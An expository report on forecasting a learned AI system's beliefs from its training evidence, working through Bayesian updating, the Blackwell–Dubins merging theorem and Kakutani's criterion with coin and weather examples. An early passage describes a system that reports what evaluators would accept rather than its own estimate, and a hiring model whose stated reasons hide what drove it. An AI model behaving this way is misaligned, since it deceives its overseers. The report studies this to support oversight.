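# Whether an outside observer can predict a learned AI system's beliefs from its evidence alone

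## What it means to forecast a system's beliefs from its evidence

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to assign a probability to each word that might come next in a passage. These probabilities come from the text and the procedure used to fit the program to it, which raises the question of how much a person who knew the text could work out about them. Statisticians and philosophers have asked a version of this question since the 1950s about idealised reasoners who look at the same evidence.

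*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Suppose an observer has the complete list of those texts, and nobody has ever put to the model the statement "By 1960 more people will cross the Atlantic by air than by sea." To forecast the model's belief, the observer would have to predict from that list what probability the model gives the statement.

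Most users of commercial AI systems see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. They can ask the model what it believes, but they can't look inside it, because the company keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how the model computes). Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. Its stated reasons may have little to do with what produced the recommendation, and race or gender may have played a part. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for the model's beliefs among its internal states, which a rejected candidate cannot examine.

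Asking a system what it believes does not guarantee an honest answer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can mark its answers about temperature right or wrong, because the reports contain the temperature, but they cannot mark its answers about sunshine, which nobody measured. A system that reports its own best estimate and one that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would accept as true can therefore earn the same marks throughout training and still give different answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues use this to prove that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if every mark during training is correct. Such training could still produce an honest system. An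 estimate of the system's belief based on its evidence would give the questioner something to compare its answers with.

Anyone who gives a machine a writing task also has an everyday reason to forecast its beliefs, because they are relying on a prediction of what it will write. The essay *Opinion merging for AI control* divides this prediction into a forecast of the text and a forecast of the text's effects. If the machine writes by sampling from its own probabilities, then forecasting the text requires knowing those probabilities.

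### Priors, conditioning and prediction

The vocabulary comes from Bayesian probability. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a learner holds before seeing any evidence. *Conditioning* is the rule for changing them. The learner drops every possibility that the evidence excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The probability of A after observing E is P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

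Take a learner that records the weather in some town, 1 for a day with rain and 0 for a dry day. It allows for two kinds of town. In an "even" town each day is wet with probability 1/2, whatever happened the day before; in a "wet" town the figure is 2/3. The learner gives the even town a prior probability of 1/4 and the wet town 3/4. (The mixture is one that Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, uses as an illustration, without the weather.) Before any observation, its probability of rain on the first day is the weighted average

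1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 5/8.

Now the first day turns out dry. An even town and a dry day had joint probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, a wet town and a dry day 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the two add up to 3/8. Dividing by 3/8 leaves the even town with 1/3 and the wet town with 2/3. For the second day the learner's probability of rain is

1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 11/18,

or about 0.61, slightly down from 0.625. Three dry days in a row would lift the even town to 9/17, just over half. A figure like 11/18 is a *predictive probability*: it concerns the next observation, whereas the 1/3 and 2/3 concern theories about the town.

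A prior can also be defined directly on sequences of days, without any theories. It gives each finite string of 0s and 1s a probability, where the empty string gets 1 and every string gets the sum of the probabilities of its two one-day extensions. By a standard theorem that Zaffora Blando cites, this fixes the probabilities of events about the endless record, such as "it rains on infinitely many days". In the example, the string 0 has probability 3/8 and the string 01 has 11/48, so the probability of a 1 after a 0 is 11/48 divided by 3/8. This is 11/18, as before, but the calculation doesn't mention even or wet towns. Such a prior determines in advance what the learner will forecast after every possible record. An observer who knows the prior and the record can calculate every later belief by division, provided that the learner really does condition.

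A language model's outputs have the same form. The product of its next-token probabilities along a text is its probability for the whole text. Levine and colleagues used this to measure how surprising later history was to their model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and computed the surprise of each in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, divided by its length in bytes. (A sentence of 100 bytes at one bit per byte has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.) Surprise rose for events after 1930, most markedly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. These are predictive probabilities in the strict sense, but they are probabilities of wordings. An unfamiliar style adds bits even if the event described looked likely in 1930, so an observer who wants the model's probability for the *event* must specify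 how to obtain it. The observer can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question or ask the model for a number, and the results may differ.

### Evidence in training and evidence in the prompt

Data reach a language model through training and through prompts. During training, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, often towards answers that human raters prefer. Data that change the weights in either stage are *training evidence*. *Prompt evidence* is text that a user or a program gives the model after training. It changes only the activations, the temporary values the model computes to predict the next token, so a new conversation starts from the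 same state.

Suppose someone pastes a 1955 newspaper story about airline traffic into talkie's prompt and then asks the Atlantic question. The probability may well change, but only for that conversation. If the developers instead trained the model on the story, any change would carry over to every later conversation, including those about other subjects. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a parallel distinction between standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and judgments someone is actively making. He would place the counterparts of standing beliefs in a network's weights and those of active judgments in its activations.

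Prompting and training change a model's probabilities in mathematically different ways. A model with fixed weights defines one probability distribution over texts. Because of how the model assigns probability to a text, its probabilities after a prompt are that distribution's conditional probabilities, given that the text begins with the prompt. This leaves open whether the model treats the prompt as a Bayesian would treat evidence about the world. Training replaces the distribution with another. No law of probability requires the new distribution to be the old one conditioned on the training text, since each training step is only a small numerical correction that reduces a prediction error.

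The observer's "complete list" therefore has to contain more than a library catalogue, and even the catalogue is hard to get. Willison (2026), in the weblog note *Introducing talkie*, was still hoping that the developers would release the training data. Even the developers did not know everything in it, because modern introductions and misdated documents had got through their filter. An earlier, smaller talkie could name Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the larger one has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also used a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and they concede that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. The list has to include those judgments too, because they are also training evidence.

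The question's wording also matters because it is part of the prompt. The model might give a different probability if a question about air travel in 1960 were worded differently, so an observer who forecasts "the model's probability" is always forecasting it under a particular wording.

### Agreeing, forecasting and inferring

An observer can know what a system believes without believing it herself. In the town example, she might start with the reverse of the learner's prior, giving 3/4 to the even town and 1/4 to the wet one. After the same dry day, her own probability of rain is 35/66, about 0.53. If she knows the learner's prior, she can still calculate the learner's probability of rain as 11/18, about 0.61. This forecast of the learner's belief is exactly right, even though she disagrees with the learner about the rain.

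Something similar happens, less exactly, with history. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answer to a question about a second world war was that none was coming, since "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though the answer also warned of "smouldering animosities" and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. A historian steeped in the newspapers of 1930 could plausibly have predicted an answer of that kind, hedges included, without doubting for a moment that the war took place. (One answer read with hindsight is of course no test of whether she could.)

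Philosophers described this kind of forecasting long before language models existed. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked what determines the beliefs of a man called Karl, given all the physical facts about him. Part of his answer was a principle of charity. In its crude version, we credit Karl with our own beliefs. Lewis preferred a version in which we start from Karl's "life history of evidence and training" and credit him even with the mistakes we would have made on the same evidence. Roughly, Karl and his interpreter need to share a method of learning, though their conclusions may differ. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, used a similar idea to predict behavior. He proposed working out which beliefs a system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then expecting it to act on them. His first rule is to attribute the relevant truths that the system's experience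 has made available. False beliefs need a special history, such as being told something untrue by a trusted acquaintance.

Both recipes are harder to apply to a language model. Almost everything talkie's experience made available was other people's testimony, so the special history that Dennett treats as an exception is the normal case, and the observer must guess how the model weighs a confident editorial against a cautious one. Lewis saw a larger difficulty, which is that Karl's training may have changed his method of learning as well as his conclusions. Where common sense was not enough to work out the effect on his method, Lewis proposed to idealise it away and apply the principle less strictly. This is a large idealisation for a language model, because the weights that training changes also determine how the model responds to evidence in a later prompt.

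An observer can also forecast a system's probabilities by consulting her own, if she has good reason to think the two agree. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is relevant because it gives conditions under which Bayesians who watch the same data come to agree in the long run. But agreement helps a forecaster only if she knows about it. Two people may both put the chance of rain at 0.6 without either being able to say what the other thinks. Agreement also tends to require common evidence. Nobody alive today can come to agree with talkie about transatlantic travel without forgetting how people crossed the ocean after 1930, whereas forecasting talkie's probability requires only a good model of how it learns.

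Another task is to infer a system's beliefs from its outputs. The observer asks related questions and finds the probability that best accounts for the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this approach, treating belief as a hidden quantity behind many responses. The method doesn't use a list of training texts, so its success would not show that such a list is enough to predict the system's beliefs. Outputs can still help an observer make predictions from evidence. In the town example, an observer who knew the two candidate rates but not the learner's prior could work out the prior from the learner's first forecast, 5/8, and would then need only the weather record to predict later forecasts.

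### Whether there is a belief to forecast

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model does not "really" know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They think this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they sometimes keep track of truths because doing so is useful. A text predictor might do the same. This reply shows that predicting sequences does not rule out having beliefs, but not that models have any. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the internal states they would count as belief-like may not exist.

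What it means to forecast a system's beliefs depends largely on what one takes belief to be. Interpretationists hold, in a formulation Smolin and Wilder take from Goldstein and Lederman, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On that view, whether a system has particular beliefs is largely an empirical question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents (programs that use a language model to act) have beliefs and desires according to every viable interpretationist theory, and according to every viable theory of a narrow kind that identifies belief with dispositions. It also notes that some versions of interpretationism might grant beliefs to a thermometer, which a critic could take as a reason to reject those versions.

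"Belief" normally implies a mind, and whether AI systems have minds is highly controversial. Chalmers suggests avoiding this dispute by relying on the less controversial claim that they have models of the world and probabilities. Following that suggestion, the rest of this report defines a system's belief in a statement, or in a future observation, as the probability the system assigns to it. For a language model, we read this probability from its output probabilities or from its answers. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing can accept this definition, because it assumes only that they assign probabilities.

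The definition is thin enough to include cases that one may hesitate to call beliefs. For example, a model whose prompt calls for a speech by a flat-earther will give high probability to sentences about a flat earth. Smolin and Wilder list several things that might hold a belief, including the base model, the model with a particular prompt, and the model in a particular persona. The probabilities may differ among these, so a forecast has to specify the weights, the prompt, and the question.

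## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem, with two Bayesians watching one coin

An observer seldom knows the prior of a system that someone else built, so she may have to use her own. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two Bayesians who start from different priors and condition on the same endless stream of data. They proved that, if the priors meet one condition, the two will almost surely come to give nearly the same probability to every future event.

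The theorem answered a complaint about Bayesian methods. If probabilities express personal opinion, as Leonard Savage held in 1954, two scientists may draw different conclusions from the same experiment because they started from different priors. Harold Jeffreys had already remarked in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as data accumulate (quoted in Vovk, 2023, *Convergence of opinions*). In 1949 Joseph Doob proved a similar result for a single learner, whose beliefs about an unknown quantity settle on its true value, with some important exceptions. Zaffora Blando traces the results about two learners to Savage, and Blackwell and Dubins gave them their best-known form. Statisticians found this reassuring. Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that the approximate merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions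 of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized the theorem: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." The words in brackets stand for the theorem's mathematical condition.

### Absolute continuity and total variation distance

The learner in the weather example gave probability 1/4 to an "even" town, where each day is wet with probability 1/2, and 3/4 to a "wet" town, where that probability is 2/3. Let P be this undecided learner's prior over endless weather records, and let Q be the prior of a second learner who is certain that the town is even.

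Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q gives probability zero to every event that P does. This holds in the example because P is a mixture in which Q has weight 1/4, so P's probability for any event is at least a quarter of Q's, and Q's must be zero whenever P's is. The reverse doesn't hold, because P gives probability 3/4 to the event that the long-run share of wet days is 2/3, and Q gives it zero. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible. Zaffora Blando reads the one-sided relation as a comparison of dogmatism, in which the undecided learner rules out nothing that the certain learner allows, though the certain learner may rule out more.

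The events in this definition include some that no finite record can settle. Suppose one learner is certain that the town is even and another is certain that it is wet. Both give positive probability to every finite record, even a thousand dry days in a row. But they disagree completely about the infinite record, because the first is certain that the long-run share of wet days is 1/2 and the second is certain that it isn't. Mathematicians call such priors *orthogonal*, and neither is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

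The *total variation distance* between two probability measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. On a single day, rain has probability 1/2 in the even town and 2/3 in the wet one, so the distance is 1/6. Over two days, the largest difference is for the event that both are wet, which has probability 1/4 in the even town and 4/9 in the wet one, so the distance is 7/36, or about 0.19. The distance cannot shrink as the record grows, since every event about the first two days is also an event about the first three. For the endless record it reaches 1, the largest possible value, because the long-run share of wet days is 2/3 with probability 1 in the wet town and probability 0 in the even one.

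### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two learners with priors P and Q watch the same observations. After n observations, each has a conditional forecast of everything that comes later, and dₙ is the total variation distance between the two forecasts. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem states that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P (Q ≪ P), then dₙ goes to zero except on a set of records to which Q gives probability zero. Kalai and Lehrer (1994), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, proved that the converse also holds in this setting, so Q ≪ P whenever the forecasts merge with Q-probability one.

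The proof given here follows QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open collection on computational economics. It works with the *likelihood ratio* Zₙ, which is Q's probability for the record so far divided by P's. Zₙ starts at 1. In the weather example, a dry first day has probability 1/2 for the certain learner and 3/8 for the undecided one, which makes the ratio 4/3. A wet first day gives 1/2 divided by 5/8, or 4/5. The undecided learner, who expects a dry day with probability 3/8, therefore expects an average ratio of

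3/8 × 4/3 + 5/8 × 4/5 = 1,

which is the value before the observation. The same thing happens at every later stage. To average over the possible next ratios, one multiplies each by P's probability for the observation that leads to it. This cancels P's probability and leaves Q's, and Q's probabilities for the possible next observations add up to one. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*, and Zₙ is one by P's lights.

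Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges, with probability one, to a finite limit, here called Z. If Q ≪ P, Q's probability for any event equals the integral of Z over that event under P. Z is therefore positive with Q-probability one, since the integral over the event "Z = 0" is zero. In the weather example, Zₙ is always four times the undecided learner's current probability for the even town. It tends to 4 if the record comes from an even town and to 0 if it comes from a wet one. The certain learner assigns probability zero to the second outcome.

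The next step expresses the distance in terms of Z. Relative to P, Q makes a complete endless record Z times as likely, and a factor Zₙ of this is due to the part already observed. For the future alone the factor is Z/Zₙ. The total variation distance between two measures is half the average of how far this factor lies from 1, so

dₙ = (P's average of |Z − Zₙ|, given the first n observations) / 2Zₙ.

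Suppose the undecided learner currently gives the even town probability w. Then Zₙ is 4w, and Z will turn out to be 4 with probability w and 0 with probability 1 − w. The formula gives

dₙ = [w(4 − 4w) + (1 − w)4w] / 8w = 1 − w.

The distance between the two learners is the probability that the undecided one still assigns to the wet town. This probability is 3/4 at the start and 2/3 after one dry day, and it approaches zero over time if the town is even.

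In general, the denominator 2Zₙ tends to 2Z, which is positive with probability one under Q, so it remains to show that the numerator, P's average of |Z − Zₙ|, goes to zero. The difference itself goes to zero, but its average might not if P kept giving a small probability to enormous differences. If Z has an upper bound, as in the weather example, this can't happen and the average goes to zero. If Z has no upper bound, the proof cuts it off at some M and treats the excess separately. In the limit, the excess adds at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M on the actual record. Z is finite, so this amount is zero for a large enough M. The numerator therefore goes to zero, and so does dₙ.

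The distance between the learners' beliefs can grow on average before it shrinks, even though they see the same evidence. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes, where P gives each of them 1/5 and Q gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The distance starts at 0.2. If an observation then reveals only whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three, the expected distance rises to 0.233 under Q and 0.3 under P. A further observation that reveals the outcome brings the distance to zero.

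### A sceptic and an optimist

QuantEcon's main example is a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown. One learner, the sceptic, thinks heads unlikely and has a Beta(1, 8) prior, with density 8(1 − p)⁷. The other, the optimist, has a Beta(8, 1) prior, with density 8p⁷. Both densities are positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Each learner's prior over infinite sequences of flips is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, so the theorem applies in both directions.

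After n flips with k heads, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + k)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (8 + k)/(n + 9). The sceptic starts as if he had already seen one head and eight tails, and the optimist as if he had seen eight heads and one tail, so their first forecasts are 1/9 and 8/9. Their forecasts always differ by 7/(n + 9), whatever the coin does. After 600 flips the difference is about 0.0115, so for most practical purposes they agree about the next flip. In the simulated path that QuantEcon reports, from a coin of bias 0.65, the share of heads after 600 flips was 0.643, so the sceptic's forecast is about 0.635 and the optimist's about 0.647.

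The distance dₙ between their forecasts of the entire future was still 0.233 on that path, down from 0.99 at the start. They still disagree about the long run. Each learner expects the share of heads to settle at the coin's bias, so a forecast of that share is a forecast of the bias. In this model, dₙ is exactly the distance between the two learners' beliefs about the bias. After 600 flips, each learner's beliefs about the bias have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the shift of 0.0115 between the two sets of beliefs is more than half of that. The sceptic would give a probability of roughly 0.38 that the long-run share will exceed 0.641, and the optimist would give roughly 0.62.

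The gap between the next-flip forecasts shrinks as 1/n, while the spread of each learner's beliefs shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. The distance depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread, so it also shrinks as 1/√n. For a coin with bias 0.65, the distance is about 5.85/√n. The table lists the next-flip gap alongside the exact average distances that QuantEcon computes for this coin.

| Flips | Gap between next-flip forecasts | Average distance over the whole future |
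|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

The next-flip gap drops below 0.01 after about 700 flips. By the approximation, the full distance needs about 340,000.

Other coins take longer. QuantEcon also simulated 80 paths, drawing a new bias for each from the sceptic's own prior. The average distance was 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000, when about a third of the paths were still at 0.30 or more. The slowest paths came from coins with a bias below 0.004. The optimist's prior gives such coins so little probability that only a very long run of tails can overcome it.

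This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit and gives no rate. No rate could hold for all priors. If the undecided learner in the weather example had started with a probability of one in a million for the even town, it would typically need about 235 days of even-town weather to bring its distance from the certain learner down to a half. A smaller prior would take longer. An observer who knows only that absolute continuity holds therefore cannot say how much data the system needs before her beliefs are a good guide to its beliefs.

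### Strong and weak merging

Kalai and Lehrer call the convergence of dₙ *strong merging*. *Weak merging* requires the two learners' forecasts to converge only for the next observation, or for any fixed number of future observations, rather than for the entire infinite future. Strong merging implies weak merging, since an event about the next ten flips is also an event about the future. The sceptic and the optimist merge in both senses, but much faster in the weak one.

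Some learners merge weakly but never strongly. In another of QuantEcon's examples, both learners expect an endless series of independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. One expects a mean of 0 for every measurement, and the other expects a mean of 2/√m for measurement number m. Neither learns anything from the data, because both treat the measurements as independent. By the ten-thousandth measurement, their expectations are 0.02 apart, and their forecasts of the next ten or hundred measurements eventually become almost identical. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future always stays at 1. Each measurement gives evidence about which learner is right, in proportion to the squared difference between their means, 4/m. The sum 4 + 4/2 + 4/3 + … grows without limit, so an endless record distinguishes the two with certainty, however late it starts.

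If the second learner's means were 2/m instead, the squares would have a finite sum and the learners would merge strongly. The distance would fall to about 0.08 after 100 measurements. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that, for independent series of this kind, either each learner's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's or the two are orthogonal.

The distinction also matters when comparing a learner with the truth. If the coin's true bias is 0.65, the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65 with probability one. The sceptic gives this event probability zero, as does anyone whose prior spreads smoothly over the possible biases, because a smooth density gives no probability to a single point. However many flips the sceptic sees, the distance between their forecast of the whole future and the true distribution therefore remains 1. Their next-flip forecasts still tend to 0.65,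 since (1 + k)/(n + 9) approaches the share of heads. To merge strongly with the truth, the sceptic would have needed a prior that gave positive probability, however small, to the exact value 0.65.

Weak merging is enough for an observer who wants to forecast a system's next answer, or its next hundred, and it requires weaker assumptions than strong merging. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) loosens the standard further by allowing exceptions at times that become ever rarer. It identifies many cases in which near-future forecasts come to agree in this looser sense without absolute continuity, for instance when a prior is spread around the truth. The observer needs strong merging only for a single guarantee that covers all questions about the future at once, including those about long-run behaviour.

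### Whose probability the guarantee uses

"With Q-probability one" is a statement about what one learner expects. Suppose the system is certain that a coin's bias is below 1/2 and considers every such bias equally likely, while the observer considers all biases between 0 and 1 equally likely. The system's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers, so the system is certain that they will merge. The observer is not certain, because she gives a probability of 1/2 to a bias above 1/2, and in that case the distance between them tends to 1. With a coin of bias 0.7, her forecast of the next flip tends to 0.7 while the system's tends to 0.5. QuantEcon simulated 40 such pairs of learners for 3,000 flips each. By the end, every distance was within 0.004 of 0 if the coin's bias was below 1/2, or within 0.004 of 1 if it was above.

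A third measure, W, describes the process that actually generates the data, which neither party's expectations determine. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) points out that the theorem can be read as a result about two agents or about one agent and the data-generating process. An observer forecasting a system needs both readings. Suppose Q is the system's prior, P is the observer's, and Q ≪ P. Then the records on which they fail to merge have probability zero under Q. If also W ≪ Q, those records have probability zero under W as well, so the guarantee covers the actual data.

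The observer can also argue that her forecasts will merge with the system's by comparing each with the true process W. If W ≪ P and W ≪ Q, meaning that neither prior gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability under W, then with W-probability one both sets of forecasts merge with those of W, and therefore with each other. This argument doesn't require her to compare her prior directly with the system's.

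A coin with a fixed bias of 0.65 meets none of these conditions for the sceptic and the optimist, because its measure gives probability one to an event to which they both give probability zero. As QuantEcon notes, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore does not apply to the path of 600 flips, even though the two learners converge on it. The theorem does apply to the 80 paths, because their biases were drawn from the sceptic's prior. If an ordinary coin is taken to have a single definite bias, the theorem does not apply to the most familiar case of learning from data for any learner with a smooth prior.

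The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to the fixed coin. It shows that, in a model with a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities, enough data brings a Bayesian's beliefs about them close in total variation to a bell curve whose position and width depend on the data and not on the prior. With a bias of 0.65, as the number of tosses n grows, both learners' beliefs approach a bell curve centred on the observed share of heads, with variance 0.65 × 0.35/n, so they also approach each other. The theorem requires the prior to have a smooth density that is positive near the true value and the model to satisfy some regularity conditions, all of which hold for the coin.

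Doob's theorem of 1949, which might seem to cover the fixed coin too, concerns beliefs about a parameter, whereas the Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns future observations, including events such as "more than half of the remaining flips are heads". *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents a version of Doob's theorem in which a learner has a prior over an unknown parameter, each value of which gives a different distribution of the data. The learner's beliefs then concentrate around the true value, for all true values outside some set to which the prior gives probability zero. The proof uses the fact that an endless record would reveal the parameter exactly, as the long-run share of heads reveals the bias, and that a Bayesian's estimates form a martingale that converges to what the endless record would reveal.

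Liang warns that the excepted set can matter. A learner who is certain that the parameter is 0 will never learn any other value, yet the theorem still holds, because all the other values together have prior probability zero. The sceptic is far more open-minded, but the single value 0.65 also has prior probability zero, so Doob's theorem alone does not guarantee that the sceptic will learn it. For the coin, the explicit formula shows that the sceptic will. In models with infinitely many unknowns, learning can fail. QuantEcon cites Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who found in 1986 that a learner's beliefs may fail to settle on a true value that the prior had not excluded.

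Vovk's version of the theorem does not require choosing a probability measure for the data. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the infinite future. Either their forecasts converge in total variation or the data discredit at least one forecaster, which means roughly that someone betting at that forecaster's odds could win unlimited money while risking only a fixed stake. This version is attractive for an observer because lasting disagreement with the system becomes a sign that one of them is forecasting badly. However, it does not show in advance whether the disagreement will last.

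### The forecast that the theorem licenses

When the theorem's conditions hold, the observer can predict the system's beliefs from what she would believe on the same data. She conditions her own prior on the system's evidence, leaving out whatever else she knows, and uses the resulting probability of an event as her forecast of the system's probability. Her error is at most dₙ. The forecast covers only statements about the stream of data. Two learners may agree about all future observations and still disagree about which of two theories explains them, if both theories predict the same observations.

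This forecast rests on five assumptions. First, both parties change their probabilities by conditioning, since the formula for dₙ compares conditional probabilities. Second, both priors are *countably additive*, meaning that the probability of a countably infinite union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The limit theorems in the proof depend on this, but Savage's axioms do not require it, and Pomatto and colleagues show that some opinions permitted by those axioms lead to lasting disagreement even between learners with compatible priors. Third, both parties see the same evidence and are certain of what they have seen. Fourth, the system's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the observer's, and the world's measure satisfies one of the relations described above. Fifth, the data continue indefinitely, because the theorem does not bound the remaining distance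 at any finite stage.

An observer can find out something about most of these from the outside, since she may know the system's learning rule, its data and how much of it there was. But no finite set of the system's forecasts can establish absolute continuity. Suppose she has recorded the system's probability for every possible sequence of the first thousand flips, and her own prior is smooth and gives each of these sequences a positive probability. A system with exactly those probabilities might forecast every flip from 1,001 on just as she would after the same flips, in which case its prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers. Another system with the same probabilities for the first thousand flips might treat every later flip as an independent toss with a bias of exactly 0.65, which would make its prior orthogonal to hers.

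Zaffora Blando proposes a different compatibility condition for learners whose priors a computer could calculate. A sequence is *algorithmically random* for a learner, roughly, if it obeys all the statistical laws that the learner expects and a computer program could specify, such as a stable long-run share of heads. She proves that two such learners merge if they agree about which sequences are random. This makes it clearer what they must share, which is a view of the large-scale regularities in the data. But it is again a condition on the whole prior, so a finite list of forecasts cannot confirm it either.

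The observer therefore has to know something about how the system was built. The theorem helps when she only partly knows the system's prior. For example, she might know that the system learns about a coin from some Beta prior with positive parameters, but not which one. All such priors are absolutely continuous with respect to one another, so if her own is among them, she can be sure that the condition holds. She still would not know whether 600 flips are enough, because that depends on the unknown parameters.

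## Bayesians who see the same data and never agree

The sceptic and the optimist, with their different Beta priors, come to agree because neither rules out anything that the other allows. Suppose instead that one learner is certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Both apply Bayes' rule after every flip, but neither has a second hypothesis to shift probability to, so after a million flips they still forecast 0.30 and 0.75. QuantEcon uses this pair to show how merging fails when priors are orthogonal. The gap between their next-flip forecasts stays at 0.45. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, because the first learner is certain that the share of heads will settle at 0.30 and the second is certain that it won't.

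If an observer had one of these priors and used her own beliefs to forecast a system with the other, her forecast would be off by 0.45 on every flip. She could avoid this error by being less certain. But open-minded learners can also disagree forever, and on some questions they can do so even when their priors meet the theorem's condition.

### How lasting disagreement violates absolute continuity

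Miller and Sanchirico's proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem shows what absolute continuity contributes. In it, the two learners bet with each other. For the pair above, the formula for the stakes gives the first learner $2.33 on tails, and the first learner pays $2.11 on heads. The first learner expects to win 0.70 × 2.33 − 0.30 × 2.11 dollars per flip, and the second expects 0.75 × 2.11 − 0.25 × 2.33. Both equal one dollar, apart from rounding. If they bet on every flip, then by the law of large numbers each is certain of winning an average of one dollar per flip in the long run. One learner's gain is the other's loss, so the event "the first learner wins a dollar per flip on average" has probability 1 under the first learner's beliefs and 0 under the second's.

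The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose Q assigns positive probability to a future in which P and Q differ infinitely often, by at least some fixed amount, on the probability of some coming event. Each time this happens, the two learners can make a bet that each expects to win by a dollar. The stakes stay bounded because the disagreement at these times is never smaller than the fixed amount, and the learners can choose events that settle before the next bet begins. By the law of large numbers, some event then has positive probability under Q and zero probability under P, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

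Miller and Sanchirico think this makes the theorem less impressive. They picture the possible records as a branching tree, with probabilities for the next observation at each branching point. A prior is any way of filling in these numbers, and updating by Bayes' rule only means reading them off as the record grows. If someone filled in two trees independently at random, there would be no reason to expect similar numbers far out in them. Whatever makes two learners' forecasts converge must therefore already be in their priors.

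In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart question whether rational learners must have priors that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. They ask which prior the others should be measured against. For endless records, no single prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some other prior. An observer therefore can't infer from a system's rationality that its beliefs will approach hers.

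### Kakutani's criterion

For learners who treat the observations as independent, Kakutani's theorem gives an exact test of how far their priors may differ. It uses a measure of similarity called the *Hellinger affinity*. For a single observation, one multiplies the two learners' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and adds the results over all outcomes. The affinity is 1 if the learners have the same probabilities and 0 if they consider no outcome in common possible. For the two coin learners it is

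√(0.30 × 0.75) + √(0.70 × 0.25) ≈ 0.893.

The theorem assumes that the learners agree about which outcomes are possible for each individual observation. If the product of the affinities over all observations is positive, each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. If the product is zero, the priors are orthogonal. For the coin learners, each flip multiplies the product by 0.893, so it is about 0.00001 after 100 flips.

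For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ, the affinity is e^(−μ²/8), so the product over all measurements is positive exactly when the squared differences have a finite sum. The criterion therefore explains why the learners in the previous section merged when their means for measurement m differed by 2/m, but not when the difference was 2/√m.

The size of the 2 doesn't matter, because a difference of c/m allows merging for any c, while a difference of c/√m makes the priors orthogonal for any nonzero c. With a difference of 0.1/√m, the product of the affinities would still be above one half after 10²⁰⁰ measurements. Both learners consider every finite list of measurements possible, and no list that anyone could collect would reliably distinguish their priors, yet the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1. Agreeing on which finite histories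 are possible is therefore not enough for strong merging.

### Consensus or polarization

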